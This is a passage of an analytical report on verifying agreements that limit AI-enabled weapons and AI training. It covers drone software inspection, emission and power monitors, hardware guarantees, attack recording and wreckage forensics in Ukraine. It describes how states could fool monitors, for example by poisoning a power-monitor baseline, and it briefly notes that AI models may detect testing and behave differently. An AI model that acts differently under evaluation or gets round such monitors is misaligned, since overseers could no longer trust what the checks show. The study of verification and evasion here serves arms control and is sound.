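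White proposed adapting ROSE, a set of tools that the US Department of Energy had developed to speed up scientific programs of up to a million lines. ROSE could analyse a whole program at once, while compilers usually process one file at a time. In C and C++, two files can contain different definitions of the same function. The final program uses whichever comes first, without warning, and a separate build file sets the order. An inspector who read each file on its own might therefore see nothing wrong. White describes a working attack of this kind that needed only five files and fewer than 60 lines, and ROSE could detect it. Because the tools were open source, the host could examine them too, and both sides could add their own rules.

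White also wanted to keep part of the inspection secret, because a developer who knows which checks to expect can write code that passes them. He argued that the inspector should not work only in the developer's presence or to a tight deadline, and should be able to test the software again when better tools appear. The host would then have to allow examination by methods it did not know in advance, which would be hard for a state protecting warhead designs to accept.

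Analysing the code does not help if the processor has a hidden function. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, far too many for an inspector to check one by one. The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser looked for hardware that both sides could examine (paper on trusted electronics for disarmament, in Reuter, Altmann and colleagues, 2019, *Science Peace Security '19*). They used the 6502, a 1975 processor that powered the Apple II home computer, in a prototype device for measuring radiation. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. Its age also helps, because nobody designing a chip for home computers in 1975 would have hidden a function in it to falsify a warhead inspection decades later.

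A state could still put a modern chip inside an old case. To guard against this, the two sides could collect old processors, cut open a random sample to compare with the original design, and use the rest for the inspection. The host would probably keep any processor that had measured a real warhead, so the inspector would have to be satisfied that the processors were genuine before the measurement.

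The same approach could produce a device to hash the drone's software. A processor as slow as the 6502 would probably need hours to hash the object detector's weights and days for each gigabyte of other software, but an inspector could wait that long for a result that both sides accepted. Such a processor could not run the object detector at a useful speed, so the drone itself would still need a modern processor that neither side could fully examine.

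## Examining the program while it runs

After confirming which binary and weights are on the drone, the inspector can run them. A running program opens hooks, sends messages, draws current and emits radio waves, all of which an inspector can record without reading the code. States would probably find tests easiest to accept, because they happen once and use invented situations. Monitoring real operations gives better evidence of use, but the state must let foreigners follow what its drones and data centres do every day.

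### Running it on chosen inputs

The drone can stay on the ground during a test. Autopilot engineers often connect the real flight computer to a simulator, which supplies false satellite positions and camera images and responds to commands as an aircraft would. An inspector could do the same, replacing the hook's motor with a meter that records every signal to open. The most useful tests simulate situations in which a parcel drone and a bomber should behave differently.

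| Simulated situation | What the declared drone should do | What another result might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Right address, empty landing pad | Open the hook | A fault |
| Right address, person on the pad | Keep the hook shut | A faulty or disabled safety check |
| Right address, no pad, parked tank | Keep the hook shut | The software accepts a tank as a place to release the load |
| Tank in view on the way to the address | Fly on | The software chooses its own destinations |

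If the hook repeatedly opened over the tank, the state would have to explain why. A single release might only mean the detector had mistaken a square hatch for a landing pad. If the hook stayed shut every time, the inspector would know how the drone behaves with these images and settings, but would have to repeat the tests for other settings the agreement lets the operator change.

An instrumented test environment also records which functions run, which files the program opens and which lines of code no test has reached. If the tests have run 95 percent of the lines, the inspector can concentrate on reading the other 5 percent, which probably contain any hidden function that nobody has triggered.

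Thomas Reinhold has proposed testing trained models on pictures with known right answers. In his example, a model must tag tanks but must not tag tanks near people. This would suit an agreement that allows AI weapons but restricts what they may attack. Such a model is openly military, so the inspector only has to check whether it follows the rule.

The inspector can also estimate how reliable the result is. If the model tags none of 3,000 new pictures of tanks near people, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that it would tag fewer than about one in a thousand such pictures. But this figure applies only to pictures of the same kind, so testing 3,000 summer scenes reveals little about tanks in snow. The inspector also has to keep the pictures secret until the test, or the state could train the model on them. Even if the model leaves a tank untagged, the surrounding program might still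 fire at it.

In the delivery drone example, the inspector would be looking for an ability that the state denies the drone has. If the detector reliably puts tanks in their own category, whatever that category is called, it can recognise tanks. A poor score is weaker evidence that it can't, because software can behave differently when it is being tested.

No test set can include every input. Suppose the hook opens whenever the delivery file contains one particular 64-bit number. As Berzins's figures showed, trying every value at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. A million computers could finish in about five hours. But the programmer could choose a 128-bit number instead, which would take the same computers about ten million billion years.

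Instead of trying values blindly, modern testing tools can record the values that a program compares with its input and try those next, so they might find the secret number in a plain 64-bit comparison within minutes. A programmer can prevent this by storing only a hash of the number, but somebody who reads the code could still ask why a delivery program hashes part of an address and compares the result with a fixed value.

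A trained model has no equivalent of a line of code that the tests never reached. Nearly every picture uses nearly all the weights, so an inspector can run all the code without trying the picture that matters. Some AI models may also detect that they are being tested.

### Recording network traffic

To learn how software is actually used, an inspector can start with its network traffic. Every transmission carries metadata, including the internet addresses of the sender and recipient, the amount of data and the time. Reinhold and Reuter compare this metadata to the labels and date stamp on an envelope. Network equipment already handles it, and many operators log it for security or police purposes. To protect secrets, the inspector could keep only the part of each address that identifies a network, discarding the part that identifies a machine.

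Metadata is better evidence of who uses the software than anything on the drone. If the drone company's control station exchanged data with a defence ministry's network before every flight, the inspector would have good reason to ask about the customer. But passing the data through a contractor would hide the connection, and a drone that loads its route from a memory card and flies in radio silence transmits nothing for the inspector to record.

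Deep packet inspection also examines the type and content of the data. Most internet traffic is now encrypted, so without the keys an inspector would see little more than its size and timing. With the keys, the inspector could read everything, including data unrelated to the agreement.

Reinhold and Reuter focus mainly on cyber operations, where packet inspection can do more. Public databases list known security flaws, and an attack on a listed flaw often needs specially built traffic that monitoring equipment can recognise. They acknowledge that packet inspection cannot directly detect attacks on unknown flaws, and that attackers can encode their traffic to avoid detection. Stored logs might still reveal an attack on an unknown flaw later. But a study they cite puts the average life of these flaws at 6.9 years, so the attack could be discovered far too late to meet Nitze's standard.

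States can also use Tor, a network that passes each connection through several servers to hide its origin. An inspector can often tell that somebody is using Tor, because the connection has to enter the network through one of its servers, but can't tell what they are doing with it.

The logs need protection from tampering. Reinhold and Reuter suggest signing each entry with a key derived from the entries before it, so that changing an old entry would invalidate all the later ones. This takes considerably more processing and storage. It also protects only what reached the log, and a state could keep its military traffic out of the log by sending it through a cable that the inspector did not know about.

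### Measuring the processor's emissions

Each time a processor's clock ticks, its circuits draw a pulse of current that depends partly on the instruction they are carrying out. The wiring acts as an aerial and emits a faint radio signal at the clock's frequency. The signal's strength varies with the program's activity, much as an AM radio signal varies with the music.

Mittelsteadt does not expect anyone to identify a drone's algorithms from these emissions. A computer runs several programs at once, and their signals mix. He sees this as an advantage, because an army might accept a sensor that cannot reveal the drone's code.

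Under his scheme, which relies on a sensor that is still theoretical, the inspector first checks the drone by other methods. The sensor, fixed to the drone, then records the approved software's emissions as a baseline. Later it compares new emissions with the baseline, and if it finds an unfamiliar pattern, the inspector returns to re-examine the software.

Mittelsteadt supports the idea with DARPA-funded research, *IDEA* (Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, 2019), which he says detected malware more than 99 percent of the time. He concludes that monitoring could detect violations "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt". But the test conditions were much easier than those on a working drone.

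Khan and colleagues recorded the signal from a clean device and cut it into overlapping fragments of about five microseconds, roughly 250 ticks of the clock on their main test board. They grouped similar fragments into a dictionary, so the system needed no examples of malware. During monitoring, it matched each new fragment to the closest entry and measured the difference. Brief mismatches also occur in normal operation, so the system averaged the differences over a short period and raised an alarm when the average crossed a threshold.

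The researchers tested the system on three small standard programs, running them on a board without an operating system and placing an antenna one to three metres away. They also built controllers for a syringe pump, a soldering iron and a robotic arm on the Arduino UNO, a hobbyist's board with a very simple processor, and monitored these with a magnetic probe. The system detected all 75 infected runs of the controllers and raised no false alarms in 75 clean runs, although the malicious code took up less than 0.01 percent of the running time.

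The headline figure of 99.5 percent is the "area under the curve" (AUC), not a detection rate. It is the chance that a randomly chosen infected run looks more abnormal than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guessed at random would score 50 percent. The number of false alarms depends on where the operator sets the threshold. To detect every small change to the code of one test program, Khan and colleagues had to accept false alarms in up to 12 percent of clean runs.

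The AUC fell as noise increased, from 99.6 percent when the signal was a hundred times as strong as the noise to 95.2 percent at ten times and 67.4 percent at about three times. A sensor on a drone would sit close to the processor, but also to several electric motors and a radio transmitter. Mittelsteadt adds that power lines and jamming equipment could disturb the readings, and that circuits give off different signals as they wear out.

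The dictionary also has to include everything the software normally does. Khan and colleagues point out that a program with twenty nested yes-or-no choices can take 1,048,576 different paths, and they consider full coverage difficult for large programs. They leave multicore processors, which run several programs at once, to future research.

Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how to monitor a processor with several cores in *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage*, which South Korea's Agency for Defense Development funded. They placed a tiny probe over each of the four cores of a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small computer of the kind that could run the delivery drone's detector. They ran four approved tasks in parallel, including encryption and a small neural network, and then started an unapproved program that searched for files on each core in turn. The AUC for detecting it was above 99.5 percent on every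 core.

Bae and colleagues suggest using the method to inspect missile systems and drones. It took them about ten hours to find the right probe positions, though this is necessary only once for each type of chip. They also had to fix the processor's clock at 600 megahertz, less than half its usual top speed, because they had not designed the method for a changing clock. The probes have to go inside the casing, so the researchers propose adding external measurement ports when a system is designed. An army would have to agree to those ports years before the first inspection. A file search is also conspicuous, so the experiment does not show whether the method would detect a change as small as two altered lines in the code that controls the hook.

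A more basic limit is that emissions reveal changes in what the processor does, which may have little to do with the software's purpose. If the company corrects a fault in its navigation software, the sensor may raise an alarm. If it replaces the detector's weights with a set trained on tanks, the sensor may detect nothing, because the processor performs the same multiplications in the same order on different numbers. The sensor may also miss a new delivery address, which changes the processor's activity even less.

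### Recognising work in a data centre

Data centres are a better place for continuous monitoring, because they don't move and already contain many sensors. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects rules on data-centre computing to become verifiable within a few years, but it rates the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as only "limited" even after five years of serious effort. Its ratings are based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread the training of a large model over many small sites, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.

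Much of the research tries to distinguish training from inference, the use of a finished model, because an agreement might let a state run its existing models but not train new ones. During training, chips process a batch of data, calculate corrections and adjust the weights, then repeat this cycle thousands of times. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham model how this repetition gives a whole facility's power consumption a regular rhythm that ordinary inference lacks. A detailed power record might therefore reveal more than the meter readings that Reinhold and Reuter had in mind.

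A state can disguise the rhythm of its computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) considers measuring power, data traffic and the numerical precision of calculations, and regards many such methods as speculative and easy to deceive. For example, a state might accept a 20 percent loss of speed to make its training look like inference. Limiting the connections between groups of chips may be harder to evade, because large training runs need the chips to exchange huge amounts of data. Inspectors could tap the cables to measure this traffic. These measures would miss a small detector trained on a single chip, because its training needs no such connections.

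Rahman and Tajdari, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), trained a classifier on over 100 hours of labelled readings from the chips' own sensors. The readings covered 93 kinds of training, 59 of them disguised, as well as 40 kinds of inference and 19 other tasks. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that the classifier was 98 percent accurate across nine types of chip. But it detected only 43 percent of cases of one disguised form of training, which adjusts a small set of added weights. Collecting the readings adds little computing time because the chips produce them anyway. Another method, which identifies inference tasks with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the computing time, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes.

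Kimpson tested an approach that needs no examples of cheating. Scher and Thiergart had suggested that an inspector could record a chip's power use while reviewing the code it was running, and later check whether the chip still behaved the same way. Their proposal applies Mittelsteadt's baseline scheme to a data centre. Kimpson attached a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre AI chip, and made 23.4 hours of recordings. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating text and idling.

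The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second intervals that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a separate test, Kimpson hid training among permitted work 188 times, and the monitor detected every case, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, and the chip was idle for most of that time. That rate is low for one chip, but a data centre with 10,000 monitored chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour at the same rate.

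Kimpson also showed how a state could sabotage the baseline. The monitor used about 28 minutes of recordings to set its alarm threshold. Adding 90 seconds of training to those recordings made the best-hidden training run undetectable, and no false alarm revealed the problem. An inspector who tested the monitor with ordinary training would also miss the sabotage, because the monitor would still flag that training. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days and test the monitor with activity that closely resembles the permitted work. The same attack could affect Mittelsteadt's sensor if a forbidden program ran on the drone while the inspector recorded the baseline.

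The experiment used one small language model on one chip, and the hidden training did not adapt to the monitor. A commercial data centre may run hundreds of different programs, and the inspector would need a recording of each. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, because the monitor responded in much the same way to training, to calculations unrelated to AI, and to a training run that threw away all its results.

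### Repeating and proving computations

An inspector can check a declared computation more directly by doing it again. In outline, this could work as follows:

1. For every job, the state records hashes of the program, weights, input and output, and gives them to the inspector.
2. A tap on the network hashes the data that actually enters and leaves the chips, so the state cannot invent a harmless job afterwards.
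3. The inspector chooses some jobs at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust repeats them and compares the outputs.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's proposal for a mutually verified data centre would provide such a computer. It could run secret programs for both sides while protecting their contents, much like the information barrier in a warhead inspection. Building it would be expensive, but the checks would need little computing. If one job in a hundred was false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false job about 95 percent of the time. Repeating 300 jobs out of a million of equal size would take 0.03 percent of the original computing. The inspector would have to allow for rounding differences between chips, as with repeated training.

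The sample contains only jobs the state has declared. Suppose a chip can complete 100 jobs an hour and the state declares 80. The chip may have been idle for the remaining time or run undeclared jobs. The inspector can repeat declared jobs to learn how much electricity they need, then compare the total with the amount the chip used. Kimpson reports that this gives a much tighter limit on how much computing could be hidden than power readings alone.

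Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for a trusted computer. With a zero-knowledge proof, the state could show that a secret model had produced a declared output. But these proofs are so slow to produce that inspectors would probably reserve them for a few important jobs. A proof also covers only the job the state chose to prove, not other work on the same chip.

### Monitoring devices attached to chips

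A permanent monitor on every chip could record all the jobs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes one such proposed device, called flexHEG. It is a small "guarantee processor" that shares a tamper-resistant enclosure with an AI chip and produces verifiable claims about what the chip has done or will do. Depending on the agreement, it could also restrict the chip. Attestation, by comparison, mainly covers the software that a chip loaded.

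Rival states would first have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security chips are good enough, because manufacturers rush them to market and buyers can't easily judge how secure the chips are. Open designs would help, but an expert can hide a weakness even in a published design. Observers have suspected the US National Security Agency of doing this with two American encryption standards. States could instead design the device together and require a justification for every design choice.

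If the two sides cannot cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the processors gave different results. The enclosure could also have two shells, one made by each side. Aarne and Petrie think this duplication would be affordable if it raised the added cost from, say, 5 percent to 10 percent.

Inspectors would also need to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, resident staff from each bloc, and detailed examination of a random sample of finished devices. If a state had tampered with a thousand devices and inspectors examined one in every thousand produced, the sample would include at least one tampered device about 63 percent of the time. A single tampered device would almost certainly escape this check, and Aarne and Petrie warn that one may be enough to extract a powerful model, which could then run on chips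 without monitors.

They list sensitive military sites and machines such as drones among the possible applications. But the system focuses on the most powerful chips, and they expect that states could exempt consumer graphics cards. One of those cards is enough to train the delivery drone's detector, and the drone runs it on a far weaker processor. The device could be much more useful for a large language model that analyses intelligence reports in a data centre.

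### Declared work can still be military

Suppose a company declares that its data centre counts vehicles in aerial photographs. If the current probes detect nothing unusual, the repeated jobs give the same answers, and the guarantee processors confirm that no other program has run, the inspector can be fairly confident that the declaration is true. But the photographs might show a motorway or the trucks at an enemy supply depot, and the program and weights could be identical in both cases.

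To tell the difference, the inspector has to learn something about the content. The mutually verified data centre could take a random sample of the photographs, search them with an agreed detector and report only what share contained armoured vehicles. A high share would be strong evidence of military use, but a low share would be weaker evidence against it, because an army may be looking for ordinary trucks, and the state could send its most revealing photographs to a site the inspector doesn't know about.

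The destination of the results may be more informative. A list of vehicles and coordinates has a different use in a road-planning office than in an artillery unit, and network metadata can sometimes distinguish the two. The delivery drone has no comparable record, because its detector sends its output to the hook through a few centimetres of wire.

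## Checking use after the event

The methods described so far examine a drone before anyone attacks with it. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) argued that inspectors should instead wait until a weapon has attacked and then check that a person controlled it. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want limits on autonomous weapons.

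Gubrud and Altmann had in mind a treaty that bans weapons which choose and attack targets by themselves but still allows remotely controlled ones. The same drone could do both, and switching modes might take only a change in software. They called it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option, and expected armies to find the attempt far too intrusive. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, added that the state could upload a different version soon after an inspection.

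This is too strong as a claim about all software. Mittelsteadt's checkpoint, running on its own processor, could rule out an autonomous release. But few existing weapons have one, and a state could replace it between visits. Altmann's practical reason is therefore the most convincing.

### Recording each attack

The treaty would require an accountable person to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon. To check this, Gubrud and Altmann propose the following steps:

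1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands that came in and went out, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The recording runs from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the order to attack. It also identifies the operator and the responsible commander, who might each hold a physical key that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. The weapon makes its own record of events such as a missile launch or a gunshot, with the time. The state keeps both recordings, in what Altmann calls "black boxes".
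3. A second device at each end, the "glass box", stores a hash of the recording and a time stamp. Both sides know its hardware and software, hence the name. The control station's hash and time stamp together form a "use of force identifier".
4. Straight after the attack, the control station sends its identifier over the radio link to the weapon's glass box.
5. A treaty organisation collects the hashes and time stamps during periodic inspections, when it also checks that the glass boxes work. It could collect them more often from a national server.
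6. Some months later, though probably not much more than a year, the organisation asks for the original recordings of certain attacks. It chooses them at random or because somebody has raised doubts. It then hashes the recordings again and compares the results with the stored hashes.

The delay is deliberate, because live monitoring could give an enemy useful information. Gubrud and Altmann also argue that a thief who stole the organisation's database would get only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but each identifier includes a time, so the thief could count an army's attacks hour by hour.

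### What the time stamps prove

Suppose an army declares a remotely controlled drone that is built like the delivery drone but drops bombs from its hook. The invented times below describe one attack.

| Time | Event | Where the system records it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:12.0 | The operator marks a truck on the screen | Control station's black box |
| 14:03:20.0 | The operator presses the release button | Control station's black box, with the time in its glass box |
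| 14:03:20.3 | The hook opens | Drone's black box, with the time in its glass box |
| 14:03:21.0 | The control station's identifier reaches the drone | Drone's glass box |

The hook opened 0.3 seconds after the order, so the order could have caused the release. If the drone's glass box had recorded the release at 14:03:19.8, the order would have come too late to cause it, and the state would have to explain what else did. The last entry shows that the drone was in contact with this control station, though strictly it shows this only for the moment 0.7 seconds after the release.

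The right sequence does not prove that a person was in control. A cheating state could have the drone choose the truck, report its choice to the control station, wait for a computer there to issue the order, and then open the hook. The times would look the same. Only the recording can show whether a person gave the order, but Gubrud and Altmann accept that proving a command came from a particular person is difficult. They aim for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge.

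Inspectors would also have to test whether the two clocks agree. If the drone's clock ran half a second slow, it would stamp the lawful release 14:03:19.8, and the army would seem to have broken the treaty. If it ran half a second fast, an unlawful release at 14:03:19.8 would be recorded as 14:03:20.3 and appear lawful.

A weapon that explodes on its target destroys its own boxes. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station then compute and store both hashes. The inspector would then have no independent record from the weapon, because all the records would come from one place that the state controls. The link may also fail in the last few seconds if the enemy is jamming it.

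These weapons are common. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets, both of which explode on impact, in September 2025, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 report from the American think tank CSIS.

### Gaps in the records

A hash can show that somebody has altered a recording, but not that an unrecorded attack took place. Tom's Hardware, citing an interview in New Scientist, reported in June 2026 that Ukraine had sent ten fully autonomous quadcopters to the front two years earlier. "There is no connection to the drone at all", said Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. Nobody could watch through the cameras, and a control station would have had nothing to record. People later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".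 According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test and officially does not field such weapons.

Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon and fit it with a glass box that independently detects when the weapon fires, so that a release without a matching order would stand out. Altmann would add inspections of bases, observation of manoeuvres, witness statements and internet searches. In the 2013 paper, Gubrud and Altmann also expected powerful autonomous weapons to need development and testing on a scale that would be hard to hide. That may be true of weapons meant to destroy ships or missile launchers, but the test with ten quadcopters apparently stayed out of the news for two years.

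Even if investigators learn of an unrecorded attack, the state might hand over a genuine recording of a different attack from about the same time. There would be many such recordings from a busy front, so the organisation would have to match the video to the place. The system would not cover the delivery drone. It is a civilian product, so nobody would register it as a weapon, and it would have no glass box if somebody used it to carry a bomb.

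Recordings are more useful against an operator who approves whatever the machine proposes. Gubrud and Altmann noticed that the US Defense Department's 2012 rules required a human operator to "select" targets but didn't make clear what that meant in practice. The operator might have to move a cursor onto the target or only say "Go". Gubrud and Altmann would require one unmistakable action to choose the target whenever there is any ambiguity, and another to start the attack. The commander would have to hold fire unless there was enough information to tell soldiers from civilians "without relying on machine assessment".

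An inspector could compare the video recordings with these rules. If an operator had approved 200 proposals in a row, each within a second, that would be good evidence that the machine was making the decisions. A slower operator who always agreed would be harder to judge.

A lawful order also doesn't guarantee that the weapon attacks the chosen target. Ukrainian troops already use drones that lock on to a target and fly the last few hundred metres on their own, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The control station's recording would have shown a person choosing a military target.

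The scheme covers only attacks. The BBC reported that Ukraine's army receives more than 50,000 video streams a month, which AI analyses to find targets and place them on a map. No weapon fires in this process, so no glass box would register it. The same applies to a drone that scouts for artillery or carries ammunition. Gubrud and Altmann did not try to cover such uses because their treaty would not forbid them, but an agreement against all military use would need another way to detect them.

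### Whether states would hand over the recordings

Altmann considers the technical and financial obstacles small. Armies already record their remotely controlled attacks, hashing software exists, and the extra cost would be negligible compared with that of the weapons. He thinks the main problem is political will, and says it is unknown whether states will release original recordings.

A state might refuse to share video of an attack for reasons unrelated to autonomy. The video could show how well its cameras work at night, or show its soldiers killing civilians. Gubrud and Altmann would let the state reveal only selected details of the attack to an orderly inquiry. A treaty could also count an unexplained refusal against the state, much as nuclear safeguards agreements do.

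Research from Uppsala University (2026) suggests that rivals built the most durable verification systems when undetected cheating could be disastrous and they had no other way to detect it. Drones fit the second condition badly, because armies at war can already learn a good deal from each other's wreckage.

There is also no treaty organisation to send the hashes to. Altmann counted more than 100 states in favour of a binding agreement and ten against, in a forum that decides by consensus. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, was still calling for binding rules in mid-2026. Altmann suggests that states could begin without a treaty by giving their hashes to a trusted intermediary. A state accused of an autonomous attack could then release its recording, and the intermediary could confirm that the recording was genuine.

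Much of the engineering remains to be done. Altmann wants researchers to build glass boxes and test them in simulations, work out rules for weapons that destroy themselves, and study systematically how states could cheat. Researchers would also have to decide how to include automatic defences against incoming missiles and shells, which the treaty would permit because people react too slowly. Hardware trials would come later and need the cooperation of states, which have already run joint projects of this kind on nuclear disarmament.

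### Evidence that needs no permission

Kallenborn also proposes checking weapons after use, but with evidence that investigators can collect without the attacker's help. Drones are cheap and armies lose them in huge numbers, so investigators have plenty of wreckage to examine. A recovered drone may contain flight logs, altitude data, pictures and video. Specialists can trace its parts to their manufacturers and reverse-engineer its software. They can also check whether it lacks a receiver or carries an AI chip, though this evidence has the weaknesses described earlier.

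If investigators recovered the delivery drone after a bombing, its log might show that it was over a trench when the hook opened. That would establish military use, which no factory inspection could do.

Investigators can also study how drones behave. A weapon that responds to a new target much faster than a person could is probably acting on its own. Coordinated movement by hundreds of drones also suggests autonomy, since people are unlikely to be able to steer and coordinate that many at once. Altmann lists similar signs, including an attack by more independent groups of drones than the army could realistically have had operators for.

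Neither sign is conclusive, because a programmer can add a two-second pause before each attack, and hundreds of drones may be following satellite routes entered before take-off. Kallenborn therefore looks for drones that change their behaviour in response to events, which a fixed route cannot explain. He also warns that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and that forensic specialists lack ready reference copies of military drone software, though they may have them for commercial models. Intercepted orders, training and doctrine could add to the evidence.

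### What investigators found in Ukraine

Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a new Russian attack drone, the V2U, in June 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reported that the agency said the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets autonomously. The drone carried one of Nvidia's Jetson boards. United24 Media reported that an operator could also fly it manually, through a SIM card for a Ukrainian mobile network. The examiners could therefore say what the drone could do, but they could not tell from the hardware whether the operator or the software had chosen the target on a particular flight.

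Calibre Defence cautioned that even a well-trained model would struggle to identify the civilian cars that soldiers on both sides use near the front, though it could recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, which look distinctive.

Later wreckage provided clearer evidence. According to CSIS, V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, while those from October and November had no modem or other external link. Without a link, the later drones could not operate in manual mode. They reportedly ran an object detector, so they may have done more than follow a pre-programmed route.

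The evidence from behaviour is weaker. CSIS describes seven V2Us that left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS takes this as a sign that the group chose its own targets. But drones recovered in the following two months still had modems, so the flight pattern alone can't rule out an operator. Some reports suggested that the Lancet made its final approach to fast targets autonomously, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought the manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's.

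The strongest published case comes from Zaporizhzhia, where a Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that Ukrainian investigators found Nvidia computers but no antennas in wreckage from this and other attacks. The computer was unencrypted, so the investigators could see the terrain images it used for navigation. They said they could also tell from its code which targets it had been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks. In their account, people had sent the drone to a particular petrol station and it selected the exact target on arrival.

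Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet in exile, adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. It also notes that the published photographs show two drones other than the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, but the rest of the case depends on Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with the accused. An international investigation would need to examine the memory.

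The findings also apply only to the drones that investigators recovered. In April 2026 CSIS had described the mass-produced Molniya as homing in on a moving, high-contrast object after an operator has locked on to it, without recognising what the object is. Both accounts may be correct, because two drones with the same name and airframe can run different software.

### After the damage

Three people were already dead when investigators opened the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia, and Altmann's organisation might not see a recording until a year after an attack. That delay could still satisfy Nitze's standard for a few illegal attacks in a long war, since they would hardly change the military balance and exposure might discourage more. Kallenborn hopes his approach will strengthen norms and deter the worst cases, though he does not expect it to stop all use of autonomous weapons.

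Neither approach works on a capability that a state keeps in reserve. Gubrud and Altmann themselves saw a "significant risk" that states would secretly prepare autonomous options for weapons they had declared to be under human control. Until a state uses such an option, there is no autonomous attack to record or wreckage to examine. A state could keep its drones under human control for years, deliver every recording on time, and then switch thousands of them to autonomous mode on the first day of a war.

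## How easily military use can be disguised

A state that plans to switch its drones to military use on the first day of a war must get them through inspection beforehand. Mittelsteadt assumes that a state with enough will and money could deceive any of the checks he proposes, but he expects the checks to make cheating more expensive. The added cost depends on the disguise, and the table ranks five options for the delivery drone from least to most effort.

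| What the state does | What the inspector sees | Check with the best chance |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the civilian software as it is | The declared drone | Evidence of use, such as flight logs from wreckage |
| Changes a setting or data file | The declared program | Hashing the settings and weights too |
| Installs another version later | The declared drone, until the change | Unannounced hashing of randomly chosen drones |
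| Keeps the military part elsewhere | A drone that takes orders by radio | Network records, inspection of the control station |
| Hides it in storage or in code | Free space, or code with an innocent-looking job | Overwriting the free space, reading the code |

### Using the civilian software as it is

A programmer could use the same three functions in a drone that delivers parcels and a drone that bombs parked trucks. The delivery drone detects the landing pad in its camera image. It tracks the pad by comparing each picture with the last, and corrects its position as the wind pushes it sideways. Once it is in place and the pad is clear, it releases the parcel. The armed drone also detects the truck, tracks it and releases a bomb.

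Release height might help distinguish a bomber from a parcel drone, because a parcel drone can come down to a few metres, while a bomber is safer higher up. Ignoring air resistance, a load released at 50 metres falls for about 3.2 seconds. If the drone is flying at 15 metres a second, the load lands about 48 metres further on, so the software has to calculate when to release it. An inspector who finds this calculation in the software of a drone that supposedly always hovers low over a pad should ask about it. But companies that drop medical supplies by parachute need a similar calculation, and a bomber hovering directly above its target in calm air doesn't need it.

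The declared drone looks for a landing pad, so with unchanged software it would not attack a truck by itself. It would, however, carry ammunition to any trench where soldiers had laid out a pad. If the company lets operators open the hook manually, the drone could also drop a bomb wherever an operator chose. The state would have no software changes to hide, but it would have to accept a civilian machine's weaknesses, such as poor resistance to jamming. Ukraine's use of ArduPilot against Russian bomber bases suggests that an army can tolerate these weaknesses.

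Reinhold and Reuter (2024) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Weapons* that the great majority of recent cyberattacks, including those presumed to be state-backed, used off-the-shelf tools. These are often more effective because the technology changes so quickly. They add that some attackers simply logged in with valid passwords obtained by deception or ordinary espionage. An inspector therefore learns little from finding attack tools on a government computer, or from finding none. Software built solely for attacks would be better evidence, but Reinhold and Reuter know of only a few destructive examples, such as Shamoon and TRITON, which attackers used against Saudi petrochemical companies.

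### Changing a setting or a file

To attack a truck autonomously, the drone has to detect trucks instead of landing pads. If its detector accepts categories as text, an operator can change the words. Otherwise, somebody has to replace the detector's weights, a file of about 12 megabytes if there are three million weights. At five minutes per drone, ten mechanics could convert a thousand drones in a little over eight hours.

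Hashing the weights and fixed settings along with the program would expose the change, but only on a visit after the mechanics had finished.

Most of the work comes earlier, in collecting aerial pictures of military vehicles, training the detector and testing it. A handful of engineers could do this far from the drone company, whose own staff might never hear of it.

A conversion that changes only data may also perform badly. Tracking software tuned for a stationary landing pad may lose a truck as soon as it drives off. If the operator changes only the words, the drone's safety check will still keep the hook shut while somebody is standing on the target. New weights can remove that protection, because a detector never trained to recognise people will not detect them.

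### Installing another version later

The state can avoid these limits by replacing the whole program. It could fly the approved version for years and keep a military one in reserve. Inspectors making an unannounced visit might find the military version on a few drones during a trial, but they are unlikely to arrive in time if the state installs it the night before an attack.

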